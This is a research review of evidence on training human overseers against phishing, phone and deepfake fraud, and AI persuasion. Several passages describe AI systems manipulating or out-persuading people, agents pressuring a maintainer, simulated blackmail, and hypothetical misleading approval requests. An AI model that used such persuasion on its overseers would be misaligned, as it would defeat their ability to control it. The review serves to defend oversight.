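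Employees were randomly assigned to training, so differences in conscientiousness or job type are unlikely to explain the result. Lain and colleagues mention a false sense of security as a possible cause. An employee who lands on a helpful company page may think that the IT department catches dangerous emails before they can do damage. They stress that they tested only one way of delivering voluntary training, so their result does not show that all such training fails.

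Warnings on the emails worked much better in the same trial. The company put a warning above the fake emails for two thirds of the employees, again chosen at random. People without warnings clicked on about 10% of the emails, while those who saw a short warning clicked on 3.6%. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. The test was optimistic because the company knew which emails were fake and could mark every one. A real filter would miss some attacks and flag some legitimate messages.

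The company also tried a simulated CEO fraud email, in which the sender poses as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion. The trial therefore has no result for the email that most resembles a false order to approve something.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) ran a second trial, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, to find out which part of embedded training helps. They sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks and interviewed 25 of them. This time training did reduce failures compared with a control group, but a message that only warned of consequences for failing again worked at least as well. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from reminding people of the threat of phishing. Few employees read the lessons, and even those with the most failures said the lessons contained nothing new or useful.

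Several attempts to improve the training made no difference. Sending the lesson a day later worked about as well as showing it at once, rewards for reporting fake emails brought no observable benefit, and compulsory lessons did not significantly help the most vulnerable employees. If reminders wear off quickly, that could partly explain why a six-week trial found a gain and a 15-month trial did not, but not why the trained employees did worse in the longer trial. Kari Kostiainen, who worked on both trials, told Cybersecurity Dive that instead of testing and tricking staff, "the emphasis could be on reminders and reporting".

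An overseer could get such a reminder as she makes a decision. For instance, before any change to payment permissions, the approval screen could show a prompt asking whether she has called the sender back to confirm the request. These trials did not test this, and she would soon stop noticing a prompt that appeared on every request.

### What 69 studies show together

The most complete summary of this research is *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), a Leiden University meta-analysis, which statistically averages the results of 69 studies. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. For knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, *d* was 1.02, which is large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 85% of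 untrained people.

For behaviour, *d* was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The interval includes zero and, at its upper end, a large benefit, so the studies do not establish whether training changes behaviour. Prümmer and colleagues go too far in calling this "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour".

According to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the 0.36 figure comes from studies that compared separate groups of people. Forty-eight of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, sometimes by asking people what they did. Games and presentations looked somewhat better than discussions, but the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

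The trial at UC San Diego Health falls near the bottom of this range. Its 9.5% reduction in the odds of failing is equivalent, by a standard conversion, to a *d* of about 0.06. A meta-analysis that mixes small studies of volunteers with large workplace trials can easily produce a higher average. The large trials are a better guide to what an employer can expect from an online lesson.

### The favourable studies

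Some studies report much better results, but most of those from real workplaces lack an untrained control group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last three months, and the researchers credit the training.

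They may be right, but their design cannot show it, because the companies trained everyone and the emails changed from month to month. A fake notification from the project software Jira fooled 36% of recipients, while a delivery notice fooled none. The lowest rate of the year, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday and ignored their email.

Tóth and colleagues also say that employees who failed and received feedback were 70% less likely to fail again. This figure seems to come from the finding that about 70% of those who failed once never failed again, which is close to what would happen if nobody learned anything. Employees failed on 5.1% of the emails overall. Someone with a constant 5.1% chance of failing would have a 77% chance of getting through five more emails without failing, and a 62% chance of getting through nine.

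Other favourable results have similar weaknesses. Ho and colleagues point out that Hillman and colleagues (2023) and Kumaraguru and colleagues (2008) saw failure rates fall over time but had no true control group. Siadati and colleagues (2017) reported a benefit among 19,000 employees, but they used a statistical model instead of random assignment, and such a model can adjust only for differences the researchers recorded.

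Even a study with a control group can be inconclusive if the groups are small. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues showed some staff at a Norwegian hospital a message about the conflict between knowing the risks of phishing and clicking anyway. Later, 44% of those who had seen the message clicked on a fake email, compared with 65% of a control group. But the groups had only 32 and 34 members, so by a rough calculation the true effect could be anything from a small increase in clicking to a reduction of more than 40 percentage points. The researchers say they have not established a reliable effect.

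The best favourable result is still the 2017 mindfulness experiment by Jensen and colleagues, though a test after ten days cannot show whether the benefit lasted. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees over three rounds of fake emails.

Compulsory training for the people who fail most often has also had disappointing results. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2019 study in which a US healthcare organisation sent 20 simulated phishing campaigns to more than 5,400 employees. After the fifteenth, it required those who had clicked on at least five to take a course. They remained more likely to click than their colleagues, though the course may still have helped, since the organisation had chosen them for their poor record. An employer may do better to limit what such people can approve alone.

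The randomised workplace trials suggest that standard online phishing training changes failure rates by a few percentage points at most, and occasionally raises them. The trials provide less evidence about training with a live instructor, which none of the large ones tested, or about requests made by telephone or in person.

### Twenty overseers and one deceptive request

An average gain of 1.7 percentage points helps even less when an attacker can try several people. In the earlier example of 20 people who can each approve a false request alone, a 10% failure rate gave the attacker about an 88% chance of success. Training that worked as well as it did at UC San Diego Health would lower each person's failure rate to 8.3%, but the attacker would still have a 1 − 0.917<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, chance of success.

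The more encouraging result from the hospital system would not help much either. If interactive exercises really do cut the odds of failing by 19%, and every overseer finishes one, a 10% failure rate falls to about 8.2%. Cutting the attacker's overall chance of success to 10% would require each overseer to fail only about once in 200 requests. No training in these trials came near that rate on an email that had fooled a tenth of untrained staff.

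These figures assume that the overseers fail independently. In practice, a convincing request will tend to fool many people and a clumsy one hardly anybody. Suppose that half of all requests fool 1% of overseers and the other half fool 19%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen request fools at least one of the 20 overseers drops to about 58%. An attacker who knows which requests work will use the more convincing kind, and will fool at least one overseer more than 98% of the time.

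Overseers who talk to one another also break the assumption, but this helps the employer. In the 15-month trial, employees reported fake emails so quickly that the company could have detected a new campaign within minutes. If the first overseer to notice a false request can warn the other 19 before they decide, the attacker has far fewer chances. Training overseers to report may therefore protect the group more than training them to refuse.

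Requiring two people to approve has a larger effect than any of the lessons. Suppose the employer divides the 20 overseers into ten pairs and requires both members of a pair to approve. With no training, and each person still failing 10% of the time, the chance that at least one pair wrongly approves is about 10%. It would be higher if the two members tend to fall for the same requests, or if one trusts the other to have checked.

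## Training against callers and visitors who ask for access

An engineer can leave an email unanswered while she thinks, but it is harder to put off someone who is on the phone or standing at her desk. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that telephone attacks can work better than email partly because the victim is in a live conversation and feels pressure to respond quickly. A live attacker can also answer the victim's doubts as she raises them. Dutch researchers trained university staff to resist such requests. The training reduced compliance by much more than the phishing lessons did, but in a small telephone experiment the benefit had disappeared after two weeks.

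### Strangers who asked for office keys

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys, following a script. Beforehand, the researchers had given a randomly chosen group of the employees information on the dangers of social engineering, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Of the trained employees, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others.

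These percentages fit 17 of 46 trained employees and 45 of 72 untrained ones. With groups of that size, a rough calculation puts the true reduction between 8 and 43 percentage points. Even 8 points would be several times the gain at UC San Diego Health. But more than a third of the trained employees still gave a stranger their key, so an attacker who asked three or four of them would probably have got one.

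Half of the visitors used authority to persuade the employee, and this made no significant difference. An overseer should therefore not expect a dangerous request to sound like an order. The result is weaker evidence about orders from a real manager, because a stranger who claims authority has no power over the employee's career.

Bullee's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*, reports a larger version of the key experiment, with 162 employees, in which 58.6% of the untrained employees complied, compared with 37.0% of the trained ones. This does not appear to be a second test of the training, because the figures fit the same 46 trained employees with 44 more people added to the untrained group.

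Few people expect to give in when a stranger asks for access. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a research summary from a British centre that studies security threats, describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands. Only 3% said they would hand their office key to a stranger, and none said they would install software because of a cold call. In experiments, 59% of untrained employees handed over their key and 40% installed the software.

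### A caller who asked staff to install software

The telephone experiment copied a common fraud in which the caller pretends to be from technical support. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente on an ordinary Monday. The caller said that the target's computer was sending spam, but that this was nothing to be ashamed of, that three other people had needed the same help that morning and that the repair would take two or three minutes. To comply, the target had to open a link, type in their employee number, save a file, run it and read a code back to the caller, and could have stopped at any of these steps.

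Some departments had been trained one week earlier, some two weeks earlier and some not at all. Staff got an emailed leaflet that explained how scammers operate, how to detect them and what to do. Departmental secretaries also handed out card holders printed with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

In the control group, 12 of 26 people installed the software (46%). Among people trained a week earlier, 1 of 11 did so (9%), but among those trained two weeks earlier, 6 of 11 did (55%). The researchers concluded that such campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term.

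The groups are too small to give much confidence in the size of these effects. Bullée and colleagues reported that both the benefit after one week and its loss by the second were statistically significant (p = 0.031 and 0.022), but the test they used is unreliable for groups this small. An exact test gives p-values of about 0.06 for both comparisons, so chance alone would produce differences this large about 6 times in 100.

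The way the researchers formed the groups is a bigger problem. They chose departments at random, but after the call they asked each person whether they remembered the material, and counted anyone who did not in the control group. Like the hospital employees who finished their lessons, those who remembered the leaflet may have been more careful to begin with. The "untrained" group may also have included people who had received the leaflet and ignored it. The sample had only nine research groups, so one unusually cautious group could have changed the result.

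When asked, all 11 people in the two-week group remembered the material, but six of them installed the software anyway. Bullée and colleagues therefore say it would be too simple to conclude that they had forgotten the campaign. They suggest that the leaflet may have been too abstract to come to mind during the call, that people may have paid it little attention because they thought scams happened to others, or that the effect of spoken training might have lasted longer than that of a written leaflet.

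Training had a smaller benefit with more participants. Bullee's thesis covers 92 people in the telephone experiment, where 40% of untrained people complied, compared with 17.2% of trained people. The reduction was about 23 percentage points, compared with 37 points for the one-week group in the earlier paper.

### How often to repeat the training

If the protection lasts one week but not two, an annual course would leave overseers unprotected for about 50 weeks of the year. Repeating the leaflet every week may not solve this, because CREST warns that repeating the same message can be ineffective or even counterproductive. It recommends regular training with varied material.

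The effects of practice may last longer than those of reading. Bullée and colleagues cite a study of 192 pilots who flew emergency manoeuvres in a simulator 6 or 12 months after training. The pilots tested at 12 months did significantly worse, so their skill was still fading after half a year, whereas the leaflet's effect seems to have disappeared within days. But the pilots knew they were taking a test, and flying is their job. Bullée and colleagues also cite a study in which medical students had lost some of their resuscitation skill after ten weeks.

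An overseer could practise in the same way by taking a phone call from a trainer who plays a colleague and presses her to approve something. She would rehearse the awkward task of telling a friendly or impatient person that she will not do it yet. Neither Dutch experiment included such practice, so employers would have to test how long the benefit lasts. They could make unannounced calls to different overseers one, four and twelve weeks after the session.

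### Shoppers who disclosed their details despite a warning

Warning people at the moment of the request failed in another Dutch experiment, even though it should leave them no time to forget. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, asked visitors to a town's shopping district for personal details. Some first answered questions designed to make them think about cyberattacks, and some received a warning against disclosing personal information.

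Of the shoppers, 79.1% gave their email address and 43.5% gave nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number. About nine in ten of those who shopped online said what they had bought and where. Neither the questions nor the warning reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning increased it.

A specific rule may work where general caution does not. An employee asked for a key knows that it should not leave the office, but a shopper warned about "personal information" has to decide whether half an account number counts. Junger and colleagues similarly say that people need to learn which information is sensitive.

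But this comparison is not conclusive, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. The shoppers were answering questions in a public place and may have felt they had little to lose, while the employees were protecting something that belonged to their employer. The Dutch telephone training was also not especially specific, since "verify all requests" includes no instructions for verifying a request to remove spam.

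*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (2020), a meta-analysis, provides better support for specific rules. It found that narrowly focused training worked better than broad training, and that intensive training worked better than light training. Narrow training may have done better partly because researchers usually test people on the trick they have just taught, and the protection may not transfer to other tricks.

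"Never widen the agent's payment permissions during a call" is therefore better advice for the engineer who supervises the invoice agent than "be alert to manipulation", because she can follow it without deciding whether the caller is honest. To choose such rules, her employer would need to list the approvals that could do the most damage.

### The Arup fraud

A live request is more dangerous when the caller looks and sounds like someone the overseer knows. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud against a multinational company, and the British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the target. An employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, that mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing.

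The fraudsters then brought the employee into a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. They were all deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. The employee put the doubts aside and sent about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers. The fraud came to light when the employee later checked with head office.

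Training to recognise suspicious messages would have added little here, because the employee already suspected the first message. The mistake was to accept the video call as proof that the message was genuine. The call felt like an independent check, and several familiar faces made it more convincing, but the same criminals controlled both the message and the call.

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), an experiment with simulated scam calls, found that faking the number on the recipient's display was highly effective. A criminal can give an overseer two reasons to trust a call by faking her manager's name on the screen and her manager's voice.

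### Training people to spot fake faces and voices

A few minutes of training can help people spot artificial faces, but not reliably enough to protect an approval. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on photographs of real faces and faces made by StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021. Without training, people with ordinary face-recognition ability identified 31% of the fakes. With about five minutes of training on errors such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, the figure was 51%. Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to remember faces, identified 41% without training and 64% with it.

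A gain of 20 points is large compared with most results for phishing training. But people with ordinary ability still missed about half of the fakes, even though they were looking at still photographs and had been told that some were artificial. An overseer on a call also has to follow the conversation, and has no particular reason to look for signs of a fake. The training also depends on mistakes, such as strange teeth, that newer generators may not make. If those mistakes disappear, someone who has learned to check for them may become more confident that a fake is real.

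People also often fail to recognize synthetic voices. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech and identified the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), which tested copies of particular people's voices, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

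Even much better detection would be awkward to use, because nearly all of the calls an overseer receives are genuine. Suppose she judges 73% of both real and fake voices correctly, and receives one fake call for every 1,000 genuine ones. She would wrongly suspect about 270 genuine callers for each fake call she received, and would still miss 27% of the fakes. After a few weeks of making false accusations, she would probably stop challenging callers.

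### When a familiar voice wants an approval at once

An engineer might get a call from someone who sounds exactly like her head of department. He says suppliers are waiting, he is about to board a plane, and she must approve the agent's new permissions while he is on the line. If her training taught her to listen for an artificial voice, a good voice clone will pass her test, and she will approve the request with more confidence than she would have had without the training.

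Training should teach staff that recognising a caller's voice or face is not enough to authorise a request. They can say that they will look at the request, end the call and check it by calling back, and they should do this even when they are sure the caller is genuine. If they check only when they feel suspicious, the rule fails against attackers skilled enough not to arouse suspicion. The Arup employee exposed the fraud by checking with head office, but only after making the transfers.

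Staff find it hard to check a request from a real manager, so managers need training as well. If a head of department complains when an employee calls him back about a genuine request, everyone who hears about it will learn to skip the check. He could instead tell his staff in advance that he will never ask for an approval during a call, and then keep to that. An urgent call asking for one would then be a reason to stop, however much the caller sounded like him.

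Some overseers don't have time to verify a call before acting. A manager who hears that an AI system is harming patients may have to stop it within seconds, and patients could die if a rule forbids her to act on calls. Her employer could let her pause the system after an unverified call, if a safe fallback exists, but require a check before she restarts it or gives it new powers. An attacker could still interrupt the service with a false alarm, so the right rule depends on whether a needless pause or a delayed one would do more harm. The employer has to decide this in advance.

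## Warnings and practice against persuasion by AI

An AI system can argue with its overseer at any hour and at any length, and it now persuades people in text better than skilled humans do. Short warnings have reduced its influence on volunteers, by about half in the largest test, but nobody has tried them on overseers. AI agents have put pressure on a real software maintainer, and models have used blackmail in simulations, but the experiments below deal with argument and subtle steering.

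### AI systems against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, volunteers recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion relative to that group.

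The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved the volunteers by 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen online workers. The AI systems moved the volunteers 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then gained one point, which could be due to chance. But the coaching taught them to persuade, so the result cannot show whether training would help overseers resist persuasion.

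In the fourth experiment, eighteen professional fundraisers and an AI each asked volunteers to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 21.3. The AI changed what people did as well as what they said, though the sums were small.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Volunteers whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner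 had made things up.

An employer could therefore limit the length of the argument an agent may make when it asks for approval. This would reduce the pressure but not remove it, because the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. The researchers restricted length and speed together, so it is unclear whether a word limit alone would be enough.

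When the researchers contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer's approval takes effect at once, so this fading would come too late to prevent a bad one. A compulsory waiting period might help if persuasion fades within days, but the researchers did not measure attitudes between the first day and the fifth month.

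Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system with its own goals could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this.

### A short warning before the conversation

Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a one-paragraph warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a September 2026 paper that has not been peer reviewed. They had 3,208 Americans discuss a political topic with a model instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

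In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and one group also learned which way the model would argue. Across both experiments, attitudes changed 48% less with a warning than without one (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

Disclosing the direction of persuasion had no detectable added effect. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning that disclosed the direction reduced it by 3.5. This is encouraging for employers, who will rarely know in advance which way a manipulative system will push. But each estimate could be off by more than three points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from disclosing the direction.

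Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8 points out of 100. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning reduced this movement by about half when measured as a percentage, but by 2.1 points, rather than 4, when measured directly in points. The results differ because they averaged the percentages and the points separately across topics, and where attitudes barely move, a tiny reduction in points is a large percentage. An employer should consider both figures, since "half" sounds like more than two points.

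Some of the 8 points may not be persuasion. The model argued against each participant's first answer unless that answer was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody argues with them. This would happen with or without a warning, so the comparison between the groups is still fair. If anything, the warning prevented more than half of the real persuasion.

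A more serious doubt is that people who have just read a warning may report less change because they don't want to look gullible. One of the five questions in the first experiment asked which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation, and people have more reason to answer truthfully when money depends on it. But the main result averages that answer with the answers to four ordinary opinion questions.

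Participants also read the warning immediately before the chat, so we can't tell from this result how well the same paragraph would work in an annual course. The Dutch telephone experiment gives reason for pessimism, because the benefit of its leaflet had disappeared after two weeks. Employers who want to copy the experiment should show overseers the warning as they start work with the system.

### Warnings during the conversation

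A just-in-time warning appears at the moment software detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared these warnings with advance briefings in their AI Watchdog experiment. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had the chatbot manipulate participants at ten fixed points, for instance by flattering them, claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread, or slipping in a topic they had not raised.

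Participants made a choice after each manipulation. In one case, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel and described a cheaper, better-rated one nearby in one flat sentence. Participants could look both up on Google. The researchers counted how often people chose what the chatbot favoured, and gave them a button for flagging any message that seemed manipulative.

A separate program monitored every chat, but only two of the five groups saw its alerts. When the program flagged possible manipulation, an animated dog barked and a message appeared with the suspected type and a request to reconsider. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups had no alerts but read a briefing on the five types of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also practiced by drafting a manipulative message.

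| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group that saw this warning. Each group had only 30 people, so by a rough calculation the true reduction in compliance could be anywhere between 8 and 28 points.

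The plain briefing lowered compliance by about 12 points, and by the same rough calculation the true effect lies between 2 and 21. This effect lost statistical significance only when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the results do not show that the briefings failed. The 6-point gap between the plain briefing and the best warning could easily be chance. So could the 9-point gap between the two kinds of warning, although the researchers had expected the written reply to help. Ranking the four methods would require an experiment several times larger.

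No group talked to an honest chatbot either. Some people would have accepted the same suggestions without any flattery, so the 71.7% does not measure how many decisions the manipulation changed.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a larger effect under more favourable conditions. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and these participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the aim behind it. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3-point shift among people who saw no disclosures.

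The disclosures were this good because the chatbot wrote down which tactic it was about to use before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. The researchers tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. An employer should therefore treat 78% as the result when detection is nearly ideal. A company can sometimes read its own system's reasoning, but a system trying to deceive its overseer might not write its tactics there.

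AI Watchdog's detector used only the text. Its results differed from the researchers' script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, mostly because of false alarms, but the warnings still helped.

### Resistance without recognition

Of the 150 people in the AI Watchdog experiment, 120 flagged no messages. Those who received warnings they could dismiss flagged about as few manipulative messages as the unprotected group, but followed the chatbot much less often. Afterwards, they rated the amount of manipulation no higher than other participants did.

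People can also notice a tactic and still comply. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories and feelings more often than any other tactic (14% of the time), but followed the accompanying suggestions 73% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which people correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them but often chose the product it promoted.

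A warning can plausibly change a person's decision without changing what she believes about the chatbot. Someone who hears the dog bark may look up the hotel's rating, see that it is poor and choose the other hotel, without deciding whether the chatbot was manipulating her. People may also have noticed more manipulation than they flagged, because pressing the button took effort and earned them nothing. With groups of 30, the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in recognition.

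Many participants in the DISARM experiment did not push back against the chatbot's manipulation even when disclosures pointed it out. About 40% of their messages just continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. The disclosures lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than they lowered their willingness to act on its advice.

An employer who compared the AI Watchdog groups by number of flags would have chosen the briefings and rejected the most effective warning as useless. However, none of the warnings clearly increased flagging, so they would do little to alert an overseer's colleagues.

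Resisting persuasion without recognizing it is also risky, because whoever controls the alerts can steer an overseer who changes her decisions whenever one appears, without understanding why. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor is a second layer of persuasion and recommend that outsiders audit it.

### Inoculation

Inoculation exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. Komissarov (2026) describes two parts in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. The first is threat, in which a person realises that someone could change her mind. The second is refutation in advance, in which she works out an answer to a weak version of the argument.

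Suppose a trainer wants to inoculate the engineer who supervises the invoice agent. He gives her a practice request in which the agent claims that suppliers will go unpaid unless she widens its access within the hour. She approves it, and he shows her that the claim was false. Being fooled gives her a reason to prepare a reply, for example that a deadline does not show that the access is safe and that the finance department can confirm whether a payment is due. She should then have an answer ready when a real request arrives with a different story but the same urgency.

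Just telling an overseer that AI systems can mislead people would skip both parts. Komissarov reports that McGuire and later researchers consistently found that such supportive information protects people less than practice in refuting an argument.

The evidence for inoculation outside AI is fairly good. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites, found average effects of about *d* = 0.35 to 0.43 for inoculation and forewarning. That would make the average prepared person more resistant to persuasion than about 65% of unprepared people. According to Komissarov, the same meta-analysis found that the protection extended to arguments the preparation had not covered, whereas phishing lessons did not seem to transfer in this way. A later meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation helped people tell reliable from misleading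 content without making them distrust everything.

Inoculation can help people recognise manipulation without helping them judge what is true. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five other studies, with 7,286 people, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic but did not help them tell true claims from false ones. Their judgement of truth improved only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

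An AI agent that writes "patients will be harmed unless you act now" is using emotional pressure, but the claim may also be true. An overseer trained only to name the tactic still doesn't know whether to act. A better exercise would have the overseer name the tactic and then check the claim.

Komissarov proposes inoculation for people who use AI. Learners would experience AI's failures in exercises with gradually rising stakes, until they can decide for each output whether to accept it, verify it or pass it to a human expert. The proposal is based on informal observation of students in Komissarov's courses, who would probably have become more discriminating after several weeks of using AI even without the exercises. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea for AI.

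Two experiments come close to testing warnings and practice against persuasion by AI. The drafting exercise in AI Watchdog resembles an established form of inoculation in which people practise producing misleading messages. Participants who did the exercise followed the chatbot 59.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who only read the briefing. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, but the results show no sign of a large one.

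*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a study of 274 people. About half played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and picking the replies that would earn a reward. During the exercise, they also saw examples of manipulation and wrote persuasive messages. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels.

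People who had done the role-play had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. But the 95% interval runs from 65% lower odds to only 4% lower, so the real benefit could be negligible. Participants met the chatbot in the same session as the tutorial, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts. It also cannot show which part of the tutorial produced the benefit, because the tutorial included both lessons on how models work and examples of manipulation.

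### The cost to sound advice

A warning that makes people resist false arguments may make them resist true ones too. This would be a serious problem for an overseer, because most of a working AI system's output is presumably correct and some of it is important. A manager who has learned to distrust the system might ignore its accurate report that a backup is corrupted and restart a service she should have left alone.

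Orchinik and Rand reply that their warning had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100, and the interval runs from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. They take this as a sign that the warning was targeted, at least to some extent, and call for research on how it affects beneficial persuasion. They also point out that their political topics had reasonable arguments on both sides.

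The reply answers only part of the objection. A question about AI in general does not show whether a person would have accepted a particular sound argument. Every model in the experiments had instructions to persuade, so the warned participants were right to be suspicious, and nobody received balanced advice that the warning might have led them to distrust.

Results from the other experiments are mixed. Hackenburg's volunteers could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which suggests that a general warning would make both less persuasive. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the trained group was also somewhat less likely to give to charity, though those who did give gave more on average (about 72 compared with 63, on a scale up to $100). That average is hard to interpret because the training may have put off people who would have given little. The later inoculation meta-analysis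 is more reassuring, but its experiments mostly used fixed content such as posts and articles, not conversations.

Employers can measure how often training leads overseers to hold up sound requests by testing them on both sound and misleading ones before and after it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them misleading. Before training, overseers approve seven of the misleading requests and all 990 sound ones. Afterwards, they approve five of the misleading requests and 940 of the sound ones. The training has stopped two more misleading requests but held up 50 sound ones. That is worthwhile if a misleading request could empty a bank account and a delay lasts five minutes, but not if the delays leave patients waiting.

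### How overseers differ from the volunteers

None of the volunteers in these experiments was responsible for approving or refusing the AI's proposals. An overseer usually knows more about her subject than the volunteers did, which should help, but perhaps not much. In the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

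AI Watchdog participants never had to stay in the hotel they picked, and had little reason to spend time checking it. An engineer who could lose her job over a bad approval may check more carefully. But she may also have 200 requests to get through before lunch, and no participant worked under that kind of load.

All the chats were short, and the participants had no history with the system. An overseer may work with the same agent for months and approve hundreds of honest requests, which gives her good reason to trust it. A single misleading request can then exploit that trust. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot (a correlation of 0.22), but the researchers measured trust only afterwards, so the chat itself may have influenced it. The experiment also lasted only 30 to 40 minutes, so it could not show how months of good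 service affect an overseer's judgement.

Warnings would also become less effective over months of work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings they had seen repeatedly, though varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. In another study, people were far more likely to disregard a warning when it interrupted a task than when the same warning appeared at a quieter moment. An alert that helps someone planning an imaginary trip may not help an engineer who sees it 20 times a day.

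Most of these experiments measured movement on an opinion scale, whereas an overseer approves or refuses. A two-point shift could change the decision of an overseer who was wavering but not of one who was certain. Converting Orchinik and Rand's 48% into a number of bad approvals prevented would therefore require testing people who make approval decisions.

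## Pressure on open-source maintainers: xz Utils and a 2026 AI test

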